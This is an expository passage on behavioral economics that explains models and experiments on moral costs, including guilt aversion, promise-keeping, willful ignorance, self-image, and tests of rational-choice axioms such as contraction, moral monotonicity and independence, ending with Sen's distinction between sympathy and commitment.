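Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, model guilt as a dislike of letting someone down. With one other person, their utility function is essentially

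U = x − θ × max(0, E − y)

where x is the person's own material payoff, y is what the other person gets and E is what he expected to get. The weight θ is her guilt sensitivity. (The full version counts only the part of the shortfall that she could have prevented.) If the waiter expects $8, each dollar of tip up to $8 costs the diner $1 and saves her θ dollars of guilt. She tips exactly $8 if θ is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1.

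She can't see E, so she has to act on her belief about what the waiter believes, which economists call a second-order belief. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied the role of second-order beliefs in a trust game. Player A chooses "Out", which pays both players $5, or "In", which leaves the decision to player B. If B chooses "Don't Roll", she gets $14 and A gets nothing. If she chooses "Roll", she gets $10, and A gets nothing if a die comes up 1 and $12 otherwise, which averages $10.

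Let τ be the probability that B thinks A assigned to her rolling. B then thinks A expected 10τ dollars. Her utility is 14 − θ × 10τ if she doesn't roll and 10 if she does, so she rolls when θτ is greater than 0.4. This means she rolls if she thinks A put the chance above 40% when θ = 1, or above 80% when θ = 0.5.

Trust can therefore be self-fulfilling. If θ is 1 and both players are sure that B will roll, not rolling would gain her $4 but cost her $10 in guilt, so she rolls. If both are sure that she won't roll, she feels no guilt about not rolling, so she keeps the extra $4. B may also infer what A expects from his choice. By choosing In, he gives up a certain $5, so if he cares only about money he must expect at least $5 in return, which makes τ at least 0.5. If B reasons this way, she rolls whenever θ is above 0.8.

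In a second version, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg call guilt from blame, a person cares how much others think she meant to let them down. Suppose Cleo has $2, which Ann and Bob can each steal. Cleo expects neither to, and θ is 1.5 for both. Under the first version, stealing the $2 costs Ann $3 of guilt, so she leaves it. Under the second, her guilt depends on how much Cleo blames her, and Cleo sees only that the money is gone. If Cleo suspects Ann and Bob equally, Ann's guilt falls to $1.50, less than the $2 she gains, so she steals.

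### Promises and false consensus

Charness and Dufwenberg ran the trust game with students in Santa Barbara. Without notes, 20 of 45 B players rolled. When B could first send A a written note, 28 of 42 rolled. Notes from A to B had no such effect. In a variant where Out paid each player $7, notes from B raised the share who rolled from 25% to 49%. Across both games with notes from B, 79% of B players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise.

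Guilt aversion can explain this if a promise raises A's expectations and B knows it. To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg waited until everyone had chosen, then asked A players to guess what share of B players had rolled. They asked B players to guess the average answer of the A players who had chosen In. In all five versions of the experiment, B players who rolled gave higher guesses than those who didn't. Without messages, for example, the averages were 54% and 40%.

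However, B players who had promised guessed only 63% on average, compared with 55% for the rest. That difference looks too small to explain why they were more than twice as likely to roll. The difference may understate the effect of a promise, because each B player was guessing the beliefs of all these A players rather than those of the one who had read her note. People who already intended to roll may also have been more willing to promise.

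The false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do, could also explain the link between guesses and choices, and Charness and Dufwenberg concede they can't rule it out. A generous B may suppose that most B players are generous and that A players know it. Her choice, or the character behind it, would then produce her guess, even if guilt played no part.

*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) removed this possibility by telling people what their partners actually expected. In the first experiment, recipients in a dictator game guessed how much dictators would give on average, and each dictator saw her recipient's guess before deciding. The recipients didn't know their guesses would be passed on, so they had no reason to exaggerate, and the dictators were told this. The second experiment used a trust game, in which the first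 player could invest money and the second decided how much to return. The third repeated the Roll game.

| Experiment | Pairs | Correlation between expectation and generosity | Range allowed by sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.08 | −0.28 to 0.14 |
| Investment game | 88 | 0.09 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Roll game | 44 | −0.07 | −0.36 to 0.23 |

All three correlations are close to zero. In the Roll game, B players who rolled had seen an average guess of 42%, and those who didn't roll had seen 46%. The ranges in the last column, calculated from the correlations and the numbers of pairs, are consistent with a modest effect of expectations but not with a strong one.

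### Replies and later tests

In their review of the field, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) object that this design gives the experimenter less control over what participants think. If a dictator learns that the experimenter kept something from the recipient, she may wonder what he is keeping from her. That suspicion could change her behavior, though it is less clear why it would hide a strong response to expectations. They also note that guilt may have limits, since a taxi driver who expects a passenger's whole wallet is more likely to annoy the passenger than to make her feel guilty.

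A zero correlation could also hide opposite reactions. Someone who repays kindness with kindness may give less when her partner expected more. If A chose In because he was confident that B would roll, he was pursuing his own gain, so B owes him less than if he had taken a risk that mainly benefited her. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2018), in *Guilt averse or reciprocal*, tested whether the reactions of guilt-averse and reciprocal people cancel out, and found little evidence that they do.

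In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the promise from the expectation it creates. Students in Jena exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then made one member of each pair the dictator, with the same choice as player B, and gave half of the dictators a new partner. Dictators knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched, so the switch couldn't affect their expectations.

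| Dictators who had promised to roll | Average second-order belief (0 to 1) | Share who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the partner they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| Got a new partner, whom someone else had promised | 0.76 | 54% |
| Got a new partner, whom nobody had promised | 0.62 | 52% |

Dictators in the first two groups had almost the same beliefs about what their partners expected, but they were much more likely to keep their own promise than someone else's. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their word for its own sake, a motive that resembles the fixed cost of a lie.

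The last two rows also provide evidence on guilt aversion, because dictators were assigned new partners at random. Among all dictators with new partners, including those who had promised nothing, the average second-order belief was about 0.75 when the new partner had received a promise and about 0.60 otherwise. Yet 54% of the first group and 53% of the second rolled. The smaller group made only 90 decisions, so an effect of ten percentage points could have gone undetected.

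Other evidence is mixed. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg's review, most studies that ask people for their beliefs support guilt aversion, while studies that compare it with a preference for keeping promises are divided between the two. Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens, in *Guilt aversion in economics and psychology*, found that guilt sensitivity measured in trust and dictator games correlates well with scores on a psychologists' guilt questionnaire, so the games seem to measure a real trait. The research summary *Guilt and Fairness* describes a trust game in which guilt aversion and a dislike of unequal payoffs predict opposite responses when the first player has more at stake. Among 128 participants, raising those stakes cut cooperation by second players from 44.1% to 20.3%, which supports a dislike of unequal payoffs over guilt aversion.

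Together, these experiments give stronger evidence for a cost of breaking one's own promise than for a cost of disappointing expectations one did nothing to create.

### Why ordinary game theory is not enough

In an ordinary game, each way the game can end has one utility for each player, so B ranks the results of rolling and not rolling the same way whatever A expected. But a guilt-averse B with θ = 1 rolls if τ is 0.9 and doesn't if it is 0.2, although the money is the same in both cases.

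A's expectation is about what B will do, so an economist has to work out B's choice and A's expectation together. If the expectation were a fixed fact, the economist could add it to the description of the outcome and use expected utility as before. Psychological game theory, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989, lets economists work out the two together by making utility depend on beliefs as well as on outcomes.

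One of their examples shows why assigning different utilities to the outcomes isn't enough. A woman can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both equally, and she enjoys surprising him, so whichever gift he expects, she sends the other. He therefore can't be certain of either gift and be right, and the only equilibrium is for her to send each half the time. In an ordinary game where only one person chooses, from a short list, some definite choice is always an equilibrium.

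When a person's utility depends on her expectations about herself, even a decision that involves nobody else can have two answers, one for each choice she might have planned. Suppose she can take either $7 or a coin toss for $20 or nothing, and each dollar she falls short of what she planned to get disappoints her as much as losing another dollar would.

| Her plan | Utility of taking the $7 | Utility of tossing the coin |
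|---|---|---|
| Take the $7 | 7 | 10 − 0.5 × 7 = 6.50 |
| Toss the coin (expecting $10) | 7 − 3 = 4 | 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Whichever plan she makes, she prefers to carry it out. In the standard model, two different plans can both be best only if she is indifferent between them. Guilt towards others doesn't cause this conflict with the standard model, because it depends on their expectations rather than her own plan. For any given belief about E, a guilt-averse person maximises expected utility.

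A player's choice can also depend on what the other player will learn at the end, even if the other player can no longer act on it. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, A never finds out whether a zero payoff came from B's choice or from the die. If he was certain that B would roll, he attributes a zero to bad luck. If B's only moral concern is to avoid blame, she can then keep the $14 at no moral cost, but she might roll if A could see her choice. In an ordinary game, B would make the same choice in both cases.

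Some economists distrust these models because they can infer preferences from choices but cannot observe beliefs directly. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that experimenters can ask people to report their beliefs and pay them for accuracy, but admit that measuring beliefs well is difficult.

### Choosing not to know

A person can sometimes avoid a moral cost by controlling what others know. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's review repeats an example in which Ann has an exam on the morning after Bob's birthday party. She could take the exam two weeks later, but Bob doesn't know that. If she never tells him, he won't expect her at the party and she won't feel guilty for missing it.

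People also control what they themselves know. In an experiment published in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let dictators choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, taking $6 left the recipient with $1 and taking $5 gave him $5. About three-quarters of dictators took the $5. In another version, there was a 50% chance that the recipient's two payoffs were swapped, so that taking $6 might be best for both people. Dictators could click a button to find out, at no cost. A little under half of them didn't click. When the payoffs had not been swapped, fewer than 40% of dictators took the $5.

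A cost attached to harm can't explain why someone who would be fair if she knew the consequences avoids the information. Suppose a dictator bears a moral cost of 40 cents for each dollar she costs the recipient. If she knows that taking $6 costs him $4, the $6 is worth only 6 − 1.60 = $4.40 to her, so she takes the $5 instead. If she knows that taking $6 is best for both, she takes it. When the two cases are equally likely, clicking to find out is worth (5 + 6)/2 = $5.50 on average, while taking the $6 without clicking is worth 6 − 0.5 × 1.60 = $5.20, so she should click. More generally, free information can't make an ordinary expected-utility maximiser worse off, because she can always ignore it.

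Suppose that she bears the moral cost only if she knows about the harm. Taking the $6 without clicking is then worth the full $6 to her, so she prefers not to know. Her choice is also consistent with that of dictators who leave the game so that the recipient never learns of it, since people in both situations give less when they can avoid what would make them feel obliged to give.

Selfishness and laziness can explain some of the ignorance. About a quarter of dictators would take the $6 in either case, so they had no reason to click, and others may not have bothered. The groups were also small. But neither explanation easily accounts for why so many fewer people were fair when they could have learned the facts with one click. An economist who estimates a moral cost from fully informed choices may therefore predict too much restraint where people can avoid finding out, such as in a shop that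 doesn't say how its goods were made.

### Acts as evidence about oneself

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain why knowing might matter even when nobody else is watching. In their model, people are unsure how much they care about others. They later forget their motives but remember what they did, so they judge their character from their acts, much as an observer would. They therefore do good partly to think better of themselves. This also gives a reason why people who roll a die in private may want to look honest to themselves.

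A simplified version of their utility function is

U = x + va + sP

where x is money, a is 1 for a good act and 0 otherwise, and v is how much the person values the act itself. P is the probability she will later give to being a caring person, and s is how much that opinion is worth to her.

Suppose a cashier gives a customer $10 too much change. Half of customers are caring and value returning it at $8, while the other half value returning it at $2. For all of them, s is $5. If only caring people return the money, returning it proves that a customer is caring and keeping it proves that she isn't. A caring customer gets $8 + $5 = $13 from returning the $10, so she returns it, although the $8 alone would not have been enough. The others would get only $2 + $5 = $7, so they keep it.

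In this model, the moral cost depends on what an act reveals as well as on the person. If the shop offers $4 for returning the money, some uncaring customers return it too, so returning it is weaker evidence of good character. In equilibrium, a quarter of the uncaring customers return it. The probability that someone who returns the money is caring is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8, and the boost to her self-image falls from $5 to $4. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) use similar reasoning to explain why rewards sometimes reduce good behaviour.

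The same reasoning can explain the dictators who didn't click. Taking $6 knowing that it costs the recipient $4 is strong evidence of selfishness. Taking it without looking is weaker evidence, as long as some caring people also fail to look. If a dictator values the resulting damage to her self-image at only 30 cents, not looking is worth $5.70 to her, while clicking is worth $5.50. But if only selfish people stayed ignorant, not looking would reveal as much as knowingly doing harm, and ignorance would no longer protect her self-image.

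This account is hard to test directly because it depends on a belief the person will hold in the future. A simple rule against knowingly harming others also predicts that people will avoid the information. The two explanations make different predictions if researchers tell dictators that nearly everyone who cares about fairness clicks the button. This should lead more people to click if they are protecting their self-image, but it gives people who merely follow the rule no new reason to click.

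### Telling the models apart

An economist can separate these motives by varying, one at a time, what the recipient expects, what the person choosing knows about the harm, and what the recipient can see. The table gives the main predictions for a choice between keeping money and helping someone.

| Source of the cost | The recipient expects more | The harm is uncertain, but she can check for free | The recipient will learn what she chose |
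|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking her own promise | No change | No change | No change |
| Harm to the recipient | No change | Checks if the answer could change her choice | No change |
| Disappointing the recipient | Helps more | Checks if the answer could change her choice | No change |
| Blame from the recipient | Helps more if he can see her choice | May avoid checking if he could find out that she had | Helps more |
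| Her opinion of herself | No change | May avoid checking | No change |

Changing only one of these things is difficult in practice. If both players know from the start that A will see B's choice, A may expect better treatment, and B may then roll to avoid disappointing him rather than to avoid blame. Researchers therefore need to measure A's expectations in both versions and compare B players who face similar ones. They could instead tell only B that A will see her choice, but she would then know that they were keeping something from A, which is the objection to Ellingsen and colleagues' design. Vanberg avoided this problem by telling everyone that half of the partners would be switched and keeping secret only which ones.

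People's motives also differ, and an average can hide these differences. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, used a questionnaire to estimate how guilt-averse and how reciprocal each second player was. They showed both players the answers in one version of the experiment but not in the other. Without that disclosure, the first player has to guess the second player's motives, and the second player has to guess what the first believes about them.

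## Testing whether such choices obey the axioms of rational choice

People who give up money to tell the truth or keep a promise can be rational in the economist's sense, which requires only that one ranking of the options could explain all their choices. Economists test this with consistency rules called axioms, which don't say what a person should want. A driver who pays for the car park because illegal parking has a moral cost of $12 to her can satisfy every axiom as easily as a driver who cares only about money. Choices can violate the axioms when the moral cost depends on something other than the option itself, such as what else was available or how likely the choice is to take effect.

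### Removing an option nobody chose

Under the contraction axiom, removing options a person didn't choose should not change her choice. If she chooses x from a set F, and G is a smaller set within F that still contains x, she also chooses x from G. Someone who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and fish should still pick soup when the fish runs out. If a person always chooses exactly one option from a finite list, a fixed ranking can explain her choices if and only if they satisfy this axiom.

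The economist Amartya Sen's polite dinner guest violates the axiom that removing an option a person wouldn't have chosen should not change her choice. She takes an apple when the fruit basket holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one, because it would be rude to take the last. If an apple is worth $1 to her and taking the last one has a moral cost of $3, both choices make sense. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. For example, the same guest might eat the last apple if her host put it on her plate.

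A fixed moral cost for taking apples could not produce this reversal; the cost would have to change with the menu. But a reversal alone doesn't show that the reason is moral. In an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs, perhaps because the diner takes frogs' legs as a sign of a skilful cook.

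### Dictators with stickers

In List's dictator game, people gave less when they could also take $1. Cox, List and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, argued that these results were almost entirely consistent with the contraction axiom. That is doubtful because, under the axiom, removing the option to take $1 should affect only the 20% of dictators who used it, but the share who gave something was 36 percentage points higher without the option. The extra 16 points could be due to chance, since the groups were small. In a later version of the paper, Cox, List and colleagues (2019) say instead that recent experiments challenge rational choice theory.

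Cox and colleagues designed a more direct test, with 329 children aged 3 to 7 near Chicago as the dictators. Each child divided 12 stickers with an absent child. In one game, she started with 8 stickers and could give or take up to 4, so she could end with 4 to 12. In a second game she started with 8 and could only give, and in a third she started with 4 and could only take; in both, she could end with 4 to 8. Two more sets of games lowered these starting and final numbers, one by 2 stickers and the other by 4.

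| Range with only giving or only taking | Average kept, only giving | Average kept, only taking | Average kept when both were possible, among children who stayed in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 6.51 | 6.16 | 7.83 |
| 2 to 6 | 5.06 | 4.60 | 5.94 |
| 0 to 4 | 3.38 | 2.84 | 3.94 |

Children who could have taken stickers but didn't were less generous than children who could only give. This difference alone doesn't prove a violation of the axiom, because the last column leaves out the children who took stickers (23 of the 64 who could give or take in the first row). Under the axiom, those children can choose anything once taking is impossible, and if they then gave generously, they would lower the average in the other columns.

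The number of children who kept exactly eight is better evidence. When children could both give and take, the averages imply that at least 34 of the 64 kept eight. The axiom requires at least as large a share to keep eight when the range is 4 to 8. Cox and colleagues found that the share was significantly smaller, both when children could only give and when they could only take.

Comparing rows avoids most of the problem of children who drop out. In the last set of games, 31 children could both give and take, ending with 0 to 8 stickers. Thirty of them kept at least four, and these 30 kept 5.37 on average. Removing the options below four should therefore have changed almost nothing, yet children with a range of 4 to 8 kept an average of 6.16 or 6.51. Age could still confound this comparison, because Cox and colleagues assigned all the five- to seven-year-olds to the games in the first row.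 The analysis adjusts for age, but that adjustment can't replace random assignment.

The table also shows that children kept more when they could only give than when they could only take, although the possible divisions were the same. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only in the last row. Students showed a similar pattern in the bully game.

### Moral reference points

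Cox and colleagues keep rational choice but change the axiom. In their theory, a person judges her choice against a moral reference point, which has one number for each player. The recipient's number is the least he could end up with under the available options. The dictator's number is halfway between the least she could end up with and what she started with.

For a child who starts with eight stickers and can give or take up to four, the reference point is 6 stickers for her and 0 for the recipient. If she can only give, it is 6 for her and 4 for the recipient. Leaving the recipient with four stickers looks generous if she could have left him none, but mean if four is the least he could get.

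Their new rule, the Moral Monotonicity Axiom, applies when the smaller set still contains the original choice. If the reference point stays the same, the choice must too, as in the contraction axiom. If the reference point moves in favour of one player and stays the same for the other, the new choice can't leave the favoured player with less than before. When the child loses the option to take, the recipient's part of the reference point rises from 0 to 4, so she may give him more stickers than before but not fewer.

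The axiom also fits an experiment with adults by Oleg Korenok, Edward Millner and Laura Razzolini. Dictators always chose from the same divisions of $20, but the experimenters varied how much of it each player held at the start. As the recipient's starting share rose from nothing to the full $20, the average amount he ended up with rose from $4.05 to $5.01, $5.61 and $6.59, then fell to $6.31. The standard theory predicts no change. The new axiom predicts that the amount never falls, and the final drop was not statistically significant.

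The theory also has to explain why choices sometimes satisfy the standard axioms. In earlier dictator games, James Andreoni and John Miller varied how much it cost to give a dollar and found that people's choices were largely consistent. Cox and colleagues show that in those games their axiom rules out the same pairs of choices as the standard one. The least either player could receive in each game was zero, so the reference point varied only with the dictator's starting amount.

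The reference point is partly arbitrary. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the dictator's number need not be exactly halfway, since any point in between would explain their results equally well. The experiments are therefore evidence of which way choices move, but they don't measure the size of a moral cost.

### Choices that may not take effect

Moral costs can also make choices look inconsistent when the options stay the same and only a probability changes. *Social preferences or sacred values* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) considers a dictator who writes down a gift that takes effect only with probability p. Otherwise, the experimenter destroys her answer unread, and the recipient gets an amount fixed in advance.

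They prove that a person who cares only about results writes down the same gift at every p above zero, provided she respects stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good. For example, a 30% chance of $10 dominates both a 20% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $8. A person who respects dominance never prefers the dominated gamble, and she strictly prefers the other one if any of those chances is higher. Expected utility theory and several rival theories of choice under risk imply that people respect dominance.

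Suppose the dictator thinks a $2 gift has a better result than a $5 gift. Writing $2 gives her a chance p of the better result, while writing $5 gives her the same chance of the worse one. If her choice doesn't take effect, the result is the same either way. Writing $2 therefore dominates writing $5, whether p is 1 or 0.01. The better result is the one she ranks higher, and her ranking can include fairness and the recipient's welfare. It can also include what he will think of her, because he learns of her choice only if it takes effect.

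Economists call this kind of person a consequentialist, and they call a motive deontological if it concerns the choice itself. A purely deontological person puts duty first and uses results only to decide between gifts that duty allows. If her duty is to give $5, she also writes the same amount at every p. (An infinite moral cost for other amounts would have the same effect.)

A person with both motives changes her gift as p changes. Suppose the results alone would lead her to give $2 and duty alone would lead her to give $5. Her loss from missing each target is the square of the distance, but the results matter only if her choice takes effect. She therefore picks the gift x that maximises

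−p(x − 2)² − (x − 5)²

The best gift is x = (2p + 5)/(p + 1), which is $3.50 when p = 1, $4.40 when p = 0.25 and $4.97 when p = 0.01. As p falls, the expected cost of doing her duty falls, but the moral cost of failing to do it stays the same. The decorator likewise bears her guilt whether or not the tax office audits her.

This can separate altruism from a moral cost attached to the act, because the effect of altruism shrinks as p falls and the moral cost doesn't. It can also measure the moral cost in dollars. Suppose a dictator who doesn't care about the recipient can either keep $10 or split it equally, and choosing to keep it has a moral cost of $3. Keeping it gains her 5p dollars on average, so she keeps it if p is above 0.6 and splits it if p is lower.

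A gift that stays the same reveals little, because it fits a pure consequentialist, a pure follower of duty, and someone who would give the same amount from either motive. A change in the gift doesn't prove that the person is acting from duty either, because they may not respect dominance. In *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values*, Chen and Schonger (2022) describe someone who prefers fairer gambles. For example, a mother with one sweet may not mind which of her two children gets it, but still prefer tossing a coin to giving one child a two-thirds chance.

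### Sealed envelopes and a shredder

Chen and Schonger tested the theorem in Zurich with 264 people, most of whom could give up to 20 Swiss francs to Doctors Without Borders. Each person wrote an amount on a form and sealed it in an envelope. A wheel spin then decided whether the choice took effect, with a chance of 15 in 16 for some people and 3 in 16 for others. If it did not take effect, the experimenters shredded the envelope unopened, so they could not learn what the person had written.

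On average, people gave 25% of the money when their choice would probably take effect and 38% when it probably wouldn't. The example with two motives predicts a difference in this direction. But the experimenters could analyse only the 71 envelopes they opened, and in their main analysis the difference was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. A separate test comparing medians gave a p-value of 0.04.

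People might instead have been trying to control how much the charity could expect to receive. Chen and Schonger checked this by varying what happened to the money when they shredded an envelope. For some people the charity then got nothing, and for others it got everything. Suppose a person wants the charity to get 5 francs on average:

| Chance that her choice takes effect | Her gift if the charity otherwise gets nothing | Her gift if it otherwise gets all 20 francs |
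|---|---|---|
| 15 in 16 | 5.33 francs | 4 francs |
| 3 in 16 | 20 francs (still too little) | 0 francs |

Such a person would give more at the lower chance in one version and less in the other. In the experiment, giving rose in both versions, from 28% to 40% and from 20% to 34%.

In a second experiment, 902 people online could give money from a 50-cent bonus to the Red Cross. Average giving rose steadily from 18% when the choice was certain to take effect to 27% when it had a 1% chance of doing so, and the sample was large enough for this trend to be significant at the 5% level. However, the experimenters could see every answer, so some people may have given more at low probabilities to look generous at little expected cost.

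Mistakes could also produce the same pattern. The theorem assumes that people choose without error, but a low p reduces the expected loss from an error. Suppose a selfish dictator, whose choices follow a conditional logit, can keep the money or split it, and keeping it has a utility advantage of 2. She splits it 12% of the time when p = 1. When p = 3/16, the advantage shrinks to 0.375 and she splits it 41% of the time, without any sense of duty. Chen and Schonger found that people in Zurich spent about as long on the decision at either probability, which is evidence that they didn't think less when less was at stake. But they could still have made more errors at the lower probability while taking just as long to decide.

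Even if the shift is not an error, it may not come from duty. Shredding the envelope hides the choice from everyone except the person who made it, who may want to remember writing a generous number. Chen and Schonger distinguish this wish from duty in their theory, but their experiment doesn't separate the two.

This result matters for measuring moral costs because many experiments ask for several decisions and pay for only one, chosen at random. If people have both motives, this design makes them look more moral than they would if every decision counted. In the example above, paying for one decision in ten would raise the gift from $3.50 to $4.73.

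### Writing the act into the outcome

The person in that example seems to violate the independence axiom of expected utility. Under this axiom, if she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a chance p of A to the same chance of B, as long as both gambles otherwise lead to the same outcome C. When p = 1, she prefers giving $3.50 to giving $4.40. When p = 0.25, she prefers giving $4.40, although C is the same fixed gift in both cases.

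The violation disappears if an outcome includes what she wrote as well as who got what. C is then no longer the same in both gambles, because one of them ends with "the experimenter shredded my $3.50" and the other with "the experimenter shredded my $4.40". Chen and Schonger write her utility as u(x, d), where x is the result and d is her decision. Her expected utility is

EU = p × u(result if d takes effect, d) + (1 − p) × u(fixed result, d)

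If u is minus the sum of the squared distances of the recipient's money from $2 and of d from $5, it gives the same choices as the earlier formula. She is therefore an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who cares about one more thing.

The same applies to tax evasion. The decorator may refuse to hide her cash but accept a friendly bet with the same odds and payoffs. Her choices are inconsistent if outcomes are only sums of money, but not if cheating is part of the outcome.

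The same remedy works for the polite guest, since "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" can count as different options. Critics of Sen's examples argue that the description of an option should include whatever matters to the person choosing. Both sides can agree that the guest is sensible, but they disagree about whether to account for her manners in the axioms or in the descriptions of the options.

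Redescribing outcomes makes the theory harder to test. If every option counts as a new one whenever the menu changes, no choice can violate the contraction axiom, and even a guest who chose at random from each menu would satisfy it. The axioms would also require the guest to rank options that never appear on the same menu, such as the last apple and one of two apples, so she could never reveal her preference by choosing between them.

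An economist can recover some of the lost content by limiting in advance what may enter the description of an option. He might let the guest's options differ only in whether the apple is the last one. She could then refuse a last apple without being inconsistent, but switching from an apple to a pear because the basket also contained a plum would still count as inconsistent. For gifts, he could commit to the formula with two squared distances and equal weights. From gifts of $3.50 at p = 1 and $4.40 at p = 0.25, he can work out both targets and predict a gift of $4 at p = 0.5. If she gives $3, the formula is wrong. Separately collected appropriateness ratings impose a similar limit. When utility depends on beliefs, as with guilt aversion, he also has to specify which beliefs count.

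### Duty in one game but not in another

Limiting the description would be easiest if each person had one general tendency to put duty before results. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, looked for such a tendency in 548 people, mostly German students. They first asked people to choose between a €15 donation to children with cancer and €2 for another participant, and analysed only the 93% who chose the donation. In six further games, people could get the better result only by doing something questionable.

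| Game | What the better result required | Share who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Paying another participant €2 so that he would trigger a €20 donation, instead of making a €15 one | 20% |
| Trolley problem | Redirecting a donation, so that one patient would die and three would live | 22% |
| Group donation | Giving up a symbolic vote for a donation already lost, so that someone else would get €2 | 32% |
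| Red lights | Breaking a pointless rule to save one's own money | 37% |
| Lie | Telling another participant that an option would pay him more when it would pay him less | 39% |
| Statement | Declaring support for the destruction of the environment, in private | 44% |

Confusion doesn't seem to explain the refusals. Bénabou and colleagues gave 122 other people versions of the games in which the unobjectionable act produced the better result, and between 88% and 96% chose that act in each game. Real consequences also made little difference in the trolley problem, where the donations paid for tuberculosis treatment in India. When their choice might take effect, 24% of people refused to redirect a donation, compared with 21% when the choice was hypothetical.

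Refusing in one game barely predicted refusing in another, with correlations between games ranging from −0.09 to 0.19. The next table compares the number of times people refused with what the six rates above would produce if the choices were independent.

| Number of refusals | Observed (approximate) | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% |
| One | 27% | 28% |
| Two or three | 50% | 55% |
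| Four or more | 10% | 9% |

The two columns are nearly the same. Generosity was much more consistent. The amount people gave to charity in a dictator game correlated with eight other measures of how they treated others (0.20 to 0.65), but had little relation to whether they refused in the six games.

Bénabou and colleagues suggest that explaining these choices may require a larger departure from standard models of preference. But the choices don't violate any axiom if a person has one moral cost for lying, another for bribery and another for crossing on red. They are evidence against a single norm sensitivity, γ, that applies to every norm, since a person with a high γ should tend to refuse in all six games. If each act needs its own moral cost, economists have to measure each one separately, and knowing that someone won't lie doesn't help predict whether that person will bribe.

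The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the study. Both were favourable overall, with ratings of 70 and 85 out of 100, but the evaluators doubted that the games show deontological preferences to be unstable in general. Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, objects that the instability may depend on which dilemmas the researchers chose, because someone can hold firmly to one moral rule without caring about another. Capraro also thinks the trolley game may misrepresent Kant, because a person who redirects a donation fails to save one patient but arguably doesn't use that patient as a means of saving the others.

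The other evaluator, David Hugh-Jones, found the results credible but questioned whether laboratory games are the best way to study people's ethical views. David Reinstein, who managed the evaluations for The Unjournal, thought that paying a participant €2 to release a larger donation was nothing like bribing an official, and that the lie was closer to bluffing at poker. If many participants saw no bribe or lie in these games, researchers could learn little from their choices about the moral cost of bribing or lying.

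The study also can't show how consistent people are within a single game, because they played most of the games only once. The exception is the trolley problem, where they answered both the donation version and the classic version with a runaway train, about a week apart. The correlation between the two answers was 0.50, far higher than between any two of the six games. In the task with two buckets, individuals' tendency to follow the rule was also stable over a month. Both results fit Capraro's objection that people can be consistent about one rule without being consistent across all of them.

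## Is a norm a cost, a constraint or a commitment?

Every model discussed so far treats breaking a norm as a cost. Some philosophers and economists object that this misdescribes what people do when they follow a norm. Someone who keeps a promise because she gave her word may not be avoiding a bad feeling, and she may never have compared the promise with the money she could gain by breaking it.

### Sympathy and commitment

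Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguishes two ways of caring about other people. If news of torture makes a person feel sick and she acts to stop it, her motive is sympathy. If the news doesn't make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, her motive is commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a utility function, because other people's suffering lowers the person's own welfare. Sen calls actions based on sympathy egoistic for this reason. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, examines that claim and separates sympathy that is only a feeling from sympathy that moves someone to act.

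Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. If sympathy would have been his reason, he has lost nothing, since he has the apple he would have chosen and his friend is happy. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of politeness and been worse off for it. *Sen's Apples* uses the example to explain commitment as following a social norm.

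A moral cost that consists only of guilt is closer to sympathy than to commitment. In 1998 Jon Elster proposed a test using a hypothetical pill that prevents guilt. If the driver's $12 moral cost of parking illegally is all guilt and the pill costs $1, she should take it, park illegally and save $9 overall. Elster argued that anyone whom guilt can deter would refuse the pill, because taking it in order to do wrong would feel as bad as doing wrong. An economist could add a moral cost for taking the pill, but the driver's judgement that the act is wrong would then explain more of her behaviour than her discomfort does.

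Some people do seem willing to take something like the pill. Many dictators chose not to learn whether they were harming the recipient, even though they could have found out with one click. The idea that people are trying to avoid discomfort may therefore be right for only some of them.

Sen proposed that people rank their options and also rank the possible rankings of those options. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post, gives the example of someone who prefers lamb but wishes she preferred vegetarian food. She may order the vegetarian dish because of that wish. Sen concedes that observing choices can't show how common commitment is, and that researchers also need introspection and discussion.

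In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen goes further, saying that people can follow rules that don't serve any of their own goals, even unselfish ones. This conflicts with the usual view that people act on their beliefs and desires. *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005) suggests that Sen is really describing a person who forms a new goal for the occasion, to put someone else's good first. If so, an economist could add that goal to the person's utility function.

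### What a utility function describes

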